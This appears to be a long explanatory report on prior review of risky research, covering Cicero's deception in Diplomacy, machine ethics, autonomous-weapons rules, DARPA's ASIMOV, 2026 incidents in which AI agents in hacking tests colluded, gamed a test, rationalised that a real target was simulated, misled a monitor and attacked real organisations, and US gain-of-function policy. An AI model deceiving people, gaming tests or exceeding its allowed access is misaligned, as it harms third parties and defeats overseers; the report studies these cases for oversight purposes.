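In 2022, people took part in one such experiment without knowing it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had built an agent called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate privately, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. A program cannot win just by calculating, as it can in chess, because it needs allies.

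*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Meta's Cicero and described it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, and chose moves that would suit both Cicero and a potential partner. The language model then turned the plan into messages.

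Between August and October 2022 Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league. It played for 72 hours against 82 people, sent 5,277 messages and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. After one game, a player said they suspected that a Cicero account might be a bot, but the others did not pursue it. After the experiment, the researchers told all the participants that they had played with an AI agent and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

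That consent came too late to cover participation. Meta had a fair reason for secrecy, since players who know that one of the seven is a machine may gang up on it or try to trick it, making the game a poor test of negotiation. Psychologists often deceive subjects for similar reasons and explain afterwards. The harm was also slight, because players only spent a few evenings of a hobby unknowingly playing with an AI. A research ethics committee could reasonably have approved the plan, perhaps on condition that the league told its members in advance that some games might include an AI. The players fit the federal definition of human subjects, but the Common Rule does not bind a company that funds its own experiment.

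The other concern is Cicero's skill at deception. Its designers wanted an honest negotiator and trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves, but Park and colleagues, in a 2024 survey of AI deception, found betrayals in the published games. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England that it would defend it, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. Another time, the system went down for ten minutes, and Cicero explained its absence by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. That message had nothing to do with Diplomacy strategy and worked only because the other player took Cicero for a person.

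An agent that works out what people want and writes to them accordingly would interest a fraudster. Cicero was a poor tool for fraud because it could talk only about Diplomacy, and it may not have been very persuasive. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games against people in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was still limited at deception and persuasion. General-purpose chatbots have since become a much more obvious tool for fraud. In 2022, though, a committee would not have known how the research would turn out, and an IRB could have addressed risks to the 82 players but not later misuse by fraudsters.

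### The review that weapons already get

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as weapons with less autonomy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. All US weapons go through testing and management oversight, but senior officials also review autonomous ones before development and again before deployment.

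Weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised systems that protect bases from sudden or massed attacks and systems that use non-lethal force against equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department misunderstood the review's purpose and treated the 2012 version as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems at all, and that the 2023 revision mainly tried to clear this up. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes, so outsiders can hardly judge how well it works.

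The 2023 directive may soon be replaced, or may already have been. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, to keep up with the technology. The deadline fell in early September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what the department would do to limit the danger if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

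Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing review into law, require a way for operators to intervene or shut a system down, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which researchers elsewhere may well want too. The same committee urged the department to use these weapons as much as it can, and the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would do much of the checking, faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

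Many countries also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. States that have joined the protocol must determine, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons for legality under its own policy. Australia has joined, and its Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires compliance with Article 36, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website. The article nevertheless describes a hypothetical officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and no agreed standard for deciding.

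Neither review covers the experiments by Payne, by Rivera and colleagues or by Meta, because none of them involved developing a weapon. Article 36 applies earlier than the US directive because it includes the word "study", but it covers only the study of a weapon. Both reviews assess whether a weapon would be lawful and controllable in use. They address at most incidentally whether a published method might help somebody else or a test system might escape. A laboratory could spend years on software that picks targets in simulation before anyone began formal development and had to ask the senior officials for approval.

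### Ways to build a machine that judges

The directive keeps human judgement in the use of force. Researchers in machine ethics have asked how much of that judgement a machine could exercise. They have tried to build it into machines by writing rules, training models on people's verdicts and giving models written principles.

Explicit rules are the easiest to inspect. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a program that predicts what each available action would do to everyone nearby and ranks the results, first by who would be harmed and then by how badly. The researchers used model checking, a method that searches all the states a program can get into, to show that their model always picks an action that keeps people safe if there is one. This guarantee is much stronger than any available for a language model. But the robot cannot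 work out ethics for itself, because its designers set the priorities beforehand. The researchers also say that a simple ranking will fail in many situations, such as when a home robot must respect its owner's privacy but also has a duty to report something.

*Training on human verdicts* covers far more situations. The best-known example is Delphi, released in 2021 by Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. The model classified helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. People who checked its verdicts on new cases agreed with about 92% of them.

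Delphi then went online for anyone to question, and within days users had found that small changes of wording could reverse its answers. One answer endorsed genocide if it made everybody happy. In a 2022 critique, Talat and colleagues objected to the approach itself. Delphi had been trained to predict the judgements of paid online workers, and they argued that presenting an average of such judgements as a moral verdict gives it unearned authority. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described people's judgements and that nobody should take its advice. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but a weaker defence of a public website that answered any moral question in a few words.

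Delphi also only produced text, so it was not yet making autonomous ethical decisions. For that, someone would have had to connect it to a system that could act on its output, such as a robot or a hospital's booking system.

Current commercial models mostly use *written principles*. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and further training rewards the kind it rates higher. OpenAI has published a comparable set of principles, the Model Spec, and trains its reasoning models to consult it. So much ordinary product development now works this way that it is hard to tell where research on ethical judgement ends.

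Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives reasons for its principles and leaves much to the model's judgement, but for now it asks Claude to rank not undermining human oversight above its other ethical views. If Claude concludes that its developers are making a moral mistake, it may object or decline to help, but it should not deceive or sabotage them. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude, which suggests that the company does not completely trust its methods for building ethical judgement.

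### Turning an ethical robot round

A machine with good values has most of the components of a machine with bad values. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person. The other, an ethical robot, helped the "person" by using a consequence engine to predict how its actions would turn out for them and choosing the action with the best result.

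Vanderelst and Winfield then changed how the robot calculated a single value. One change made it competitive, so that it pursued its own advantage at the person's expense. Putting a minus sign in front of the value made it aggressive, so that it sought the worst outcome for the person. This required no new sensors or skills. To protect people, a robot must be able to predict what would hurt them, and Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who builds an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one. They think engineers cannot solve this problem and that it needs governance backed by law.

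The experiment's result for the robot is convincing, and the same method would work on other systems. Someone could choose the action that Delphi rated worst, or rewrite a model's constitution before training. The emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o looks similar, as if someone had reversed one general setting.

It is less clear how much an attacker gains. A robot meant only to injure people does not need an ethics program, just as a landmine does not. The inverted robot is more useful for subtler harm, such as manipulation, which requires understanding what the person wants. An ordinary robot also needs to predict consequences for people in order to be safe, so a rule that kept this ability out of robots would do more harm than it prevented.

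The danger in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot came from one value that a user, a manufacturer or a hacker might alter. A committee reviewing a new system could still use this result by asking who will be able to change the equivalent part, and whether anybody would notice.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Some philosophers would rather not build machines with moral reasoning at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected each of the reasons that machine ethicists usually give for building them. These reasons include the claims that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, that the public will trust them more, that they may reason better than people, and that building them will teach us about morality.

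Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's most important answer is the one on harm. A machine can be dangerous without needing to think about ethics. A lift door that closes on someone's arm needs a sensor that reopens it, but the sensor is not a moral agent. They say that much of what passes for machine ethics is safety engineering, and that calling it ethics may lead people to trust a machine with decisions it should not make. They also deny that a robot needs moral reasoning just because it works in a hospital or a home, since its designers can keep moral decisions out of its job. They call for a moratorium on selling machines that supposedly reason about ethics until there are better reasons for having them.

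Eight machine ethicists and commentators, including Winfield, replied to the critique in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen and colleagues, 2019). They disagreed about nearly all of the reasons for making artificial moral agents. Some, for example, did not accept that these machines were inevitable. But they agreed that studying them has considerable scientific value. This view is compatible with the critique, because a moratorium on sales would still allow laboratory research.

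Formosa and Ryan gave a fuller reply in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They argued that as robots enter richer social settings, designers will not be able to foresee and remove every moral decision, so it is better for the machines to have some moral skill. They also thought it was a mistake to argue for or against all artificial moral agents, and that people should ask which kind suits which job.

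Language models have since settled part of this in Formosa and Ryan's favour. An office agent that finds evidence of fraud in a company's email has to choose how to respond, even if it chooses to carry on with its work, and its designers could not have listed every such case. The moratorium on sales is also unworkable now that chatbots answer moral questions for large numbers of people every day. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a stronger case where people can still choose to keep the decision themselves, as a hospital can when assigning its last intensive-care bed or an army can when picking its targets.

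In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), Cave, Nyrup, Vold and Weller took a middle position, seeing good reasons to pursue machine ethics but describing four kinds of risk. An ethical machine might fail, or somebody might corrupt it, as Vanderelst and Winfield did. Machines built on one set of values might displace other moral traditions. Researchers might create something that deserves moral consideration. People who leave their moral decisions to machines might lose the ability to make them or the sense of responsibility for them.

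Prior review suits some of these risks much better than others. A committee can ask how easily a system could be corrupted and whether an experiment might create a being with interests. But it would take years of widespread use for people to lose their moral skills or for other traditions to be crowded out, so no single experiment will cause either. A committee that held a small laboratory study responsible for these effects would end up either refusing nearly every study or approving every study with a note of concern.

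### ASIMOV and its ethics advisers

One research programme on machine ethics has had advisers from the start. DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, announced it in January 2024 in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme is named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obeyed three laws.

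ASIMOV is meant to develop a way to measure ethics in autonomous weapons. The contractors build a simulator that generates military scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty, run existing targeting software through them, and score the results against the department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). DARPA hopes this will lead to "readiness levels" like those engineers use for new technology. It stresses that the programme does not develop autonomous systems or their algorithms. Directive 3000.09 would therefore not require a senior review of ASIMOV, even though the call for proposals cites the directive as a standard that such weapons must meet.

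In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, a research centre of the arms maker RTX, and the University of New South Wales. The New Republic reports a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. It quotes an unsuccessful applicant who compared the choice of contractors to a headline from a satirical newspaper, because the company that would make the weapons was also going to work out their ethics. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for the control of military robots, was less surprised and said that the makers do this anyway. He objects instead that people acquire a moral character by making bad decisions and learning from them over a lifetime, and that practising a scenario billions of times is no substitute.

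The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, has acknowledged that the goal may be impossible. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to find out more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. This is a sensible reason to fund the research. The risk is that a partly successful test would appeal to a weapons buyer more than a clear failure would, because a score looks objective.

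A weapon that behaves badly could still score highly on a benchmark that meets DARPA's criteria. In the first phase, contractors have to show that their benchmark covers most scenarios and that small changes in a scenario do not change the score much. In the second, they have to make the benchmark more compact without losing much coverage.

DARPA planned a group on ethical, legal and societal implications, separate from the contractors who build the benchmarks. The group would help define the test conditions and judge whether the simulated scenes make ethical sense. It would also advise the contractors as they work, comment on how they break military values down into measurable parts, and review how the tested software performs in each round. The group would do more than a committee that only approves a plan, because it would be involved while the contractors are still deciding what to measure,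 when advice is easiest to follow.

DARPA's advisory group lacks authority. DARPA calls it independent in one place and "contractor-led" in another, and commits only to reviewing its input. If the advisers decided that a benchmark was misleading, DARPA could proceed anyway. Their job is also mostly to judge whether the measurements are ethically sound. Their brief does not specifically include misuse, although DARPA intends to make the eventual tools public, and a simulator that finds the hardest moral cases for a weapon would also help somebody looking for situations in which the weapon fails.

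How this has worked in practice is still unknown. The programme was to last 24 months, and one contractor, CoVar, received its $8 million contract in October 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). On that schedule, the work should have finished, or nearly finished, by the end of 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, gives the programme's aims and mentions the advisers, but it doesn't report any results or any case in which their advice changed the work.

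## Incident reports: when AI tests reached the outside world

Few of the systems described so far could affect anything outside the laboratory. In 2026, however, models being tested for hacking ability broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the research. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn how much damage an attacker could do with it, and they turn off some of its usual safeguards so that it does not refuse. A typical test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

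### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models left one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a more capable prototype it had never planned to release. OpenAI had given neither model direct internet access. The models took four private collections of Hugging Face's code, along with login credentials and some internal data.

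*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been leaving each other messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to get a passing score on a test that was partly impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198.

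Some agents objected to the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another hesitated over harming a real company's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on its agents' moral judgement as a safeguard.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message system and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking test, where they found that agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a piece of shared software. Responders fixed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the software after finding that agents had taken control of it.

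OpenAI then approved restarting the experiments, according to Wijk and colleagues, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message system or what the agents' communication meant. The people who approved the restart apparently lacked information that colleagues had had since May.

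Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it knew, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI's alert. Fortune (2026) reported that when journalists asked about the incident in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. The full explanation came on 26 August.

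### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

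An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

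Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might well have stayed hidden.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the first search had also missed a fourth incident, caused by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Staff found the records in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which had not yet started work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them from ordinary training and other kinds of test, and found nothing else as serious.

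Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models kept writing that their environment was simulated. It then reran the models from various points in the recordings, changing the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, continued even as the evidence that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model was explaining away inconvenient facts in order to finish its task.

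A newer research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. In most of the reruns, however, the model kept attacking. Both corrections are good reasons to treat a company's first account of an incident as provisional.

### Meta, Google and a government tester

Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta's model had hacked another company during a test after a mistake by the testing partner gave the model internet access. The partner was again Irregular, so the same contractor was involved in the failures at two competing developers. Rigsby reported in *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* that Meta planned to publish a full account after its investigation.

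Google was slower to tell the public. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), it knew in July of three cases in which its model had entered real companies' systems, but disclosed them only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had withdrawn each time when it discovered that the company was real. That may be true, but the developer alone still decides whether to disclose such accidents, so the number of known incidents is a minimum.

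The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an incident, but it had given its agents internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour of raising the alarm.

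| Tester | First known harm or attempt | Tester detected it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 and AISI's ten out of 122 are not comparable rates, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's probably never had a working connection.

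### Who had approved the tests

None of the companies has named a person or committee that approved the tests in advance. OpenAI describes its own test as routine. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, and the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the remedies, but OpenAI does not say that either examined the test beforehand.

In a letter of 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta who may approve running a model with reduced safeguards, what criteria they use, and whether the team had followed the company's approval and risk-assessment procedures (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She gave Meta a month to reply. Any of the other developers could usefully answer the same questions. The European Commission has been making its own inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic.

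AISI has been the most open about how it decided to allow open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how its agents had behaved. They spent six days at its offices over three visits, starting on 29 July. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, though most seem to have small gaps and some seem to end early. It also let them question nine of its researchers.

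This unusually generous access produced a significant finding about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement had said that the models were after the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, in case a second check caught them cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

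The terms prevented the investigators from examining the questions that matter most for oversight. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The scope excluded the events of May, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. The investigators therefore could not examine why OpenAI had let the test continue on 27 June or who had approved the restart.

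Wijk and colleagues also could not run the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators were free to describe the terms of their work. They report that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the detail in the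 report suggests that they were not protecting OpenAI. Still, needing the company's invitation to return puts them in a weaker position than investigators who can demand access.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms with METR for its own incidents. Investigators may see records from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with them. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and no findings from it appear to be public yet.

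Two other METR projects at Anthropic show that access to evidence doesn't guarantee freedom to publish it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still tell readers about the removal.

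AISI plans to use METR as well. METR runs its own tests, and in August it reported that an initial search of them had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026). METR has done more than anyone to open these incidents to scrutiny, but it is a single organisation that depends on the cooperation of the developers it investigates.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI was already using automated systems to read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that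 the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It paused part of the training of its newest models while it made repairs, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

Anthropic suspended hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly suspended its own. Both have since resumed under conditions Anthropic set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should keep internet access off by default and verify that it is off before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the tasks are solvable. They must also tell the model what is off limits and monitor it as it works. Anthropic says it follows the same practices.

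Anthropic tried out a new monitoring system that reads records after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A separate system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a general rule that someone outside the research team must approve a risky experiment before it starts. OpenAI's approval rule covers restarting a run that someone has stopped. Anthropic's testers do carry out checks beforehand, but on their own work. Anthropic comes closer to prior review in training, where some high-risk exercises will stay suspended until staff have examined them by hand. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access for a test, so someone at least has to make that decision again each time.

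### Whether prior review would have helped

We can learn about the safety of AI laboratories from these incidents, but little about whether research on self-preservation is dangerous. Nobody had trained the models to protect themselves, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of a test. Some of OpenAI's agents even joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

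A rule requiring review only for studies of self-preservation or machine ethics would have covered none of these tests. A committee might have stretched the term "simulated conflict" to include a hacking exercise. In each test, a capable agent had tools, reduced safeguards and a task that rewarded breaking in. A harmless-sounding study with the same set-up would carry much of the same risk.

AISI's incident is the best evidence that prior review can work. The risky choice was deliberate and would have been plain to anyone who read the plan. A reviewer could have asked whether the agents needed access to the whole internet, who would be watching them, and why their instructions did not rule out deceiving real people. But the review would have had to be recent, because AISI had already assessed the risk once and that assessment was out of date.

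By contrast, an ethics board would not have caught the fault behind Anthropic's incidents. Everyone involved believed that the tests were sealed off from the internet. An application to the board would have repeated that mistake, and the board would have had no reason to doubt it. Only testing the connection would have revealed the fault. That is an engineer's job, and it would have taken much less time than a committee meeting.

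OpenAI's case falls between these two. Its agents used a previously unknown software flaw, which no committee would have found by reading a plan. But a technically competent reviewer could have spotted other weaknesses in the plan. The agents had days to work, nobody was monitoring their reasoning, and many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Requiring live monitoring would probably have limited the damage even if the flaw had remained.

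Approval can also fail when the people giving it lack information or do not take a warning seriously. OpenAI's restart on 7 July was approved, and a second committee with the same incomplete information would probably have approved it too. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer.

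An ethics board designed to protect human subjects would therefore have missed most of what went wrong. Reviewers with the skill to inspect a test environment and the authority to require monitoring would have had a good chance of preventing the AISI and Anthropic incidents, and some chance of containing OpenAI's. They would also have needed the power to stop a running test, because the clearest warnings in the OpenAI incident came after the agents had started work.

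## The record of biology: how dangerous experiments are reviewed

Biologists have had committees to check dangerous experiments for nearly 50 years, and most proposals for reviewing AI research borrow from their system, usually in its American form. The everyday safety rules for US laboratories are old and fairly stable. The rules for the riskiest experiments are newer, and the government has rewritten them several times since 2012. The latest version is only partly in force.

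### From a list of germs to a list of outcomes

In 2012, two research groups published studies in which they genetically modified H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not pass easily between them. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, cites the studies as an example of useful knowledge because they identified mutations that might let the virus spread among people. The studies also gave anyone with a suitable laboratory a starting point for making such a virus.

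Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is routine. The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

While scientists were still arguing about the bird flu studies, the government announced its first policy on dual-use research of concern. According to Akst's *Risky Research Review*, it required federal agencies to review all the studies they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in September 2014, extended oversight to universities. Researchers working with these agents had to report possible dual-use problems to their institution, which had to set up a committee to review them. That autumn the government paused funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 the White House recommended that departments carry out an extra review before funding projects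 involving enhanced pandemic pathogens.

The White House combined these rules in May 2024 and extended them to more experiments, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy deserved an A minus. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

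The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. It can apply to an experiment on any biological agent, depending on what the experiment could do to the agent, whereas the first policy applied to 15 named agents.

### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a university researcher wants to grow tuberculosis bacteria alongside a new antibiotic to see how resistance develops. The results could help doctors recognise resistant infections, but the experiment could also produce bacteria that the drug cannot kill. Before applying for federal money, the researcher has to decide whether the work could have any of seven outcomes, and attest to the answer in writing:

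1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
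6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The tuberculosis experiment could clearly have the third outcome. But an outcome counts only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in admissions that overwhelms hospitals. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so one researcher might reasonably decide that the experiment doesn't meet this condition, while another might decide that it does because resistance to a new drug would hurt patients whom the older drugs no longer help.

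If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher takes the proposal to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who understand the science and have no stake in the project. Together they make an initial comparison of the risks and benefits before the funding application goes in. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate. If the funding agency is interested, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan might change the experiment, restrict access to the laboratory, tighten computer security, or commit the researcher to warning a journal before submitting the results.

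The agency then sends everything to a single national committee, the independent third-party review body. Its members should include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists, and experts in security and law enforcement. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. The agency makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

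The policy is least clear about its most important distinction, between dangerous gain-of-function research, which no federal agency may fund, and "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund once the national body has reviewed it. Research belongs to the first category if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome with serious consequences, and to the second if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. The policy gives no numbers for either phrase. Its definition of the risk-reduction plan also excludes plans for carrying out potential dangerous gain-of-function research, although that is the only research that needs a risk-reduction plan.

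If the bacteria turn out to be more dangerous than expected once the work begins, and the project may now fall into the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise or report this, both the researcher and the university can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalties apply to a deliberately false "no" on the original form.

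Funding agencies check the researchers' answers on proposals they are considering, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, with no minimum. The process therefore depends heavily on researchers recognising the danger in their own work.

### What is in force

The national body was due in October, the funding agencies' guidance in November, and the universities' committees in January 2027. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of new research rules, still listed the policy under future changes and included no guidance on it from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. There was also no public sign that the national body existed.

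The pause is the part of the system that is certainly operating. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the national body are in place. Some universities already have review committees because earlier policies required them. At UNT Health, a university in Texas, the *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) makes the review committee a subset of the general laboratory safety committee and leaves out the members who represent the local community, although the new policy encourages universities to include such people.

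Laboratories also follow an older system for everyday safety. They work at one of four biosafety levels, which set the equipment, training and working practices for a given hazard. The levels range from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola, where staff often wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Institutional biosafety committees review most work with genetically modified material and check that the researcher has chosen the right level of containment.

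Laboratories must also report accidents. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gives them 30 days to report a significant problem, but they must immediately report a spill that clearly exposed someone at level 2, or one that may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4. A draft NIH proposal from August would extend its safety rules from genetically modified material to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

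### Private money and computer models

The 2026 policy works through federal funding. A university that takes federal life-science money must also screen its privately funded projects and report risky ones every year, but the policy does not forbid private donors from funding them. A company that takes no federal money does not have to follow the policy, although not following it may count against the company if it applies for federal funding later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

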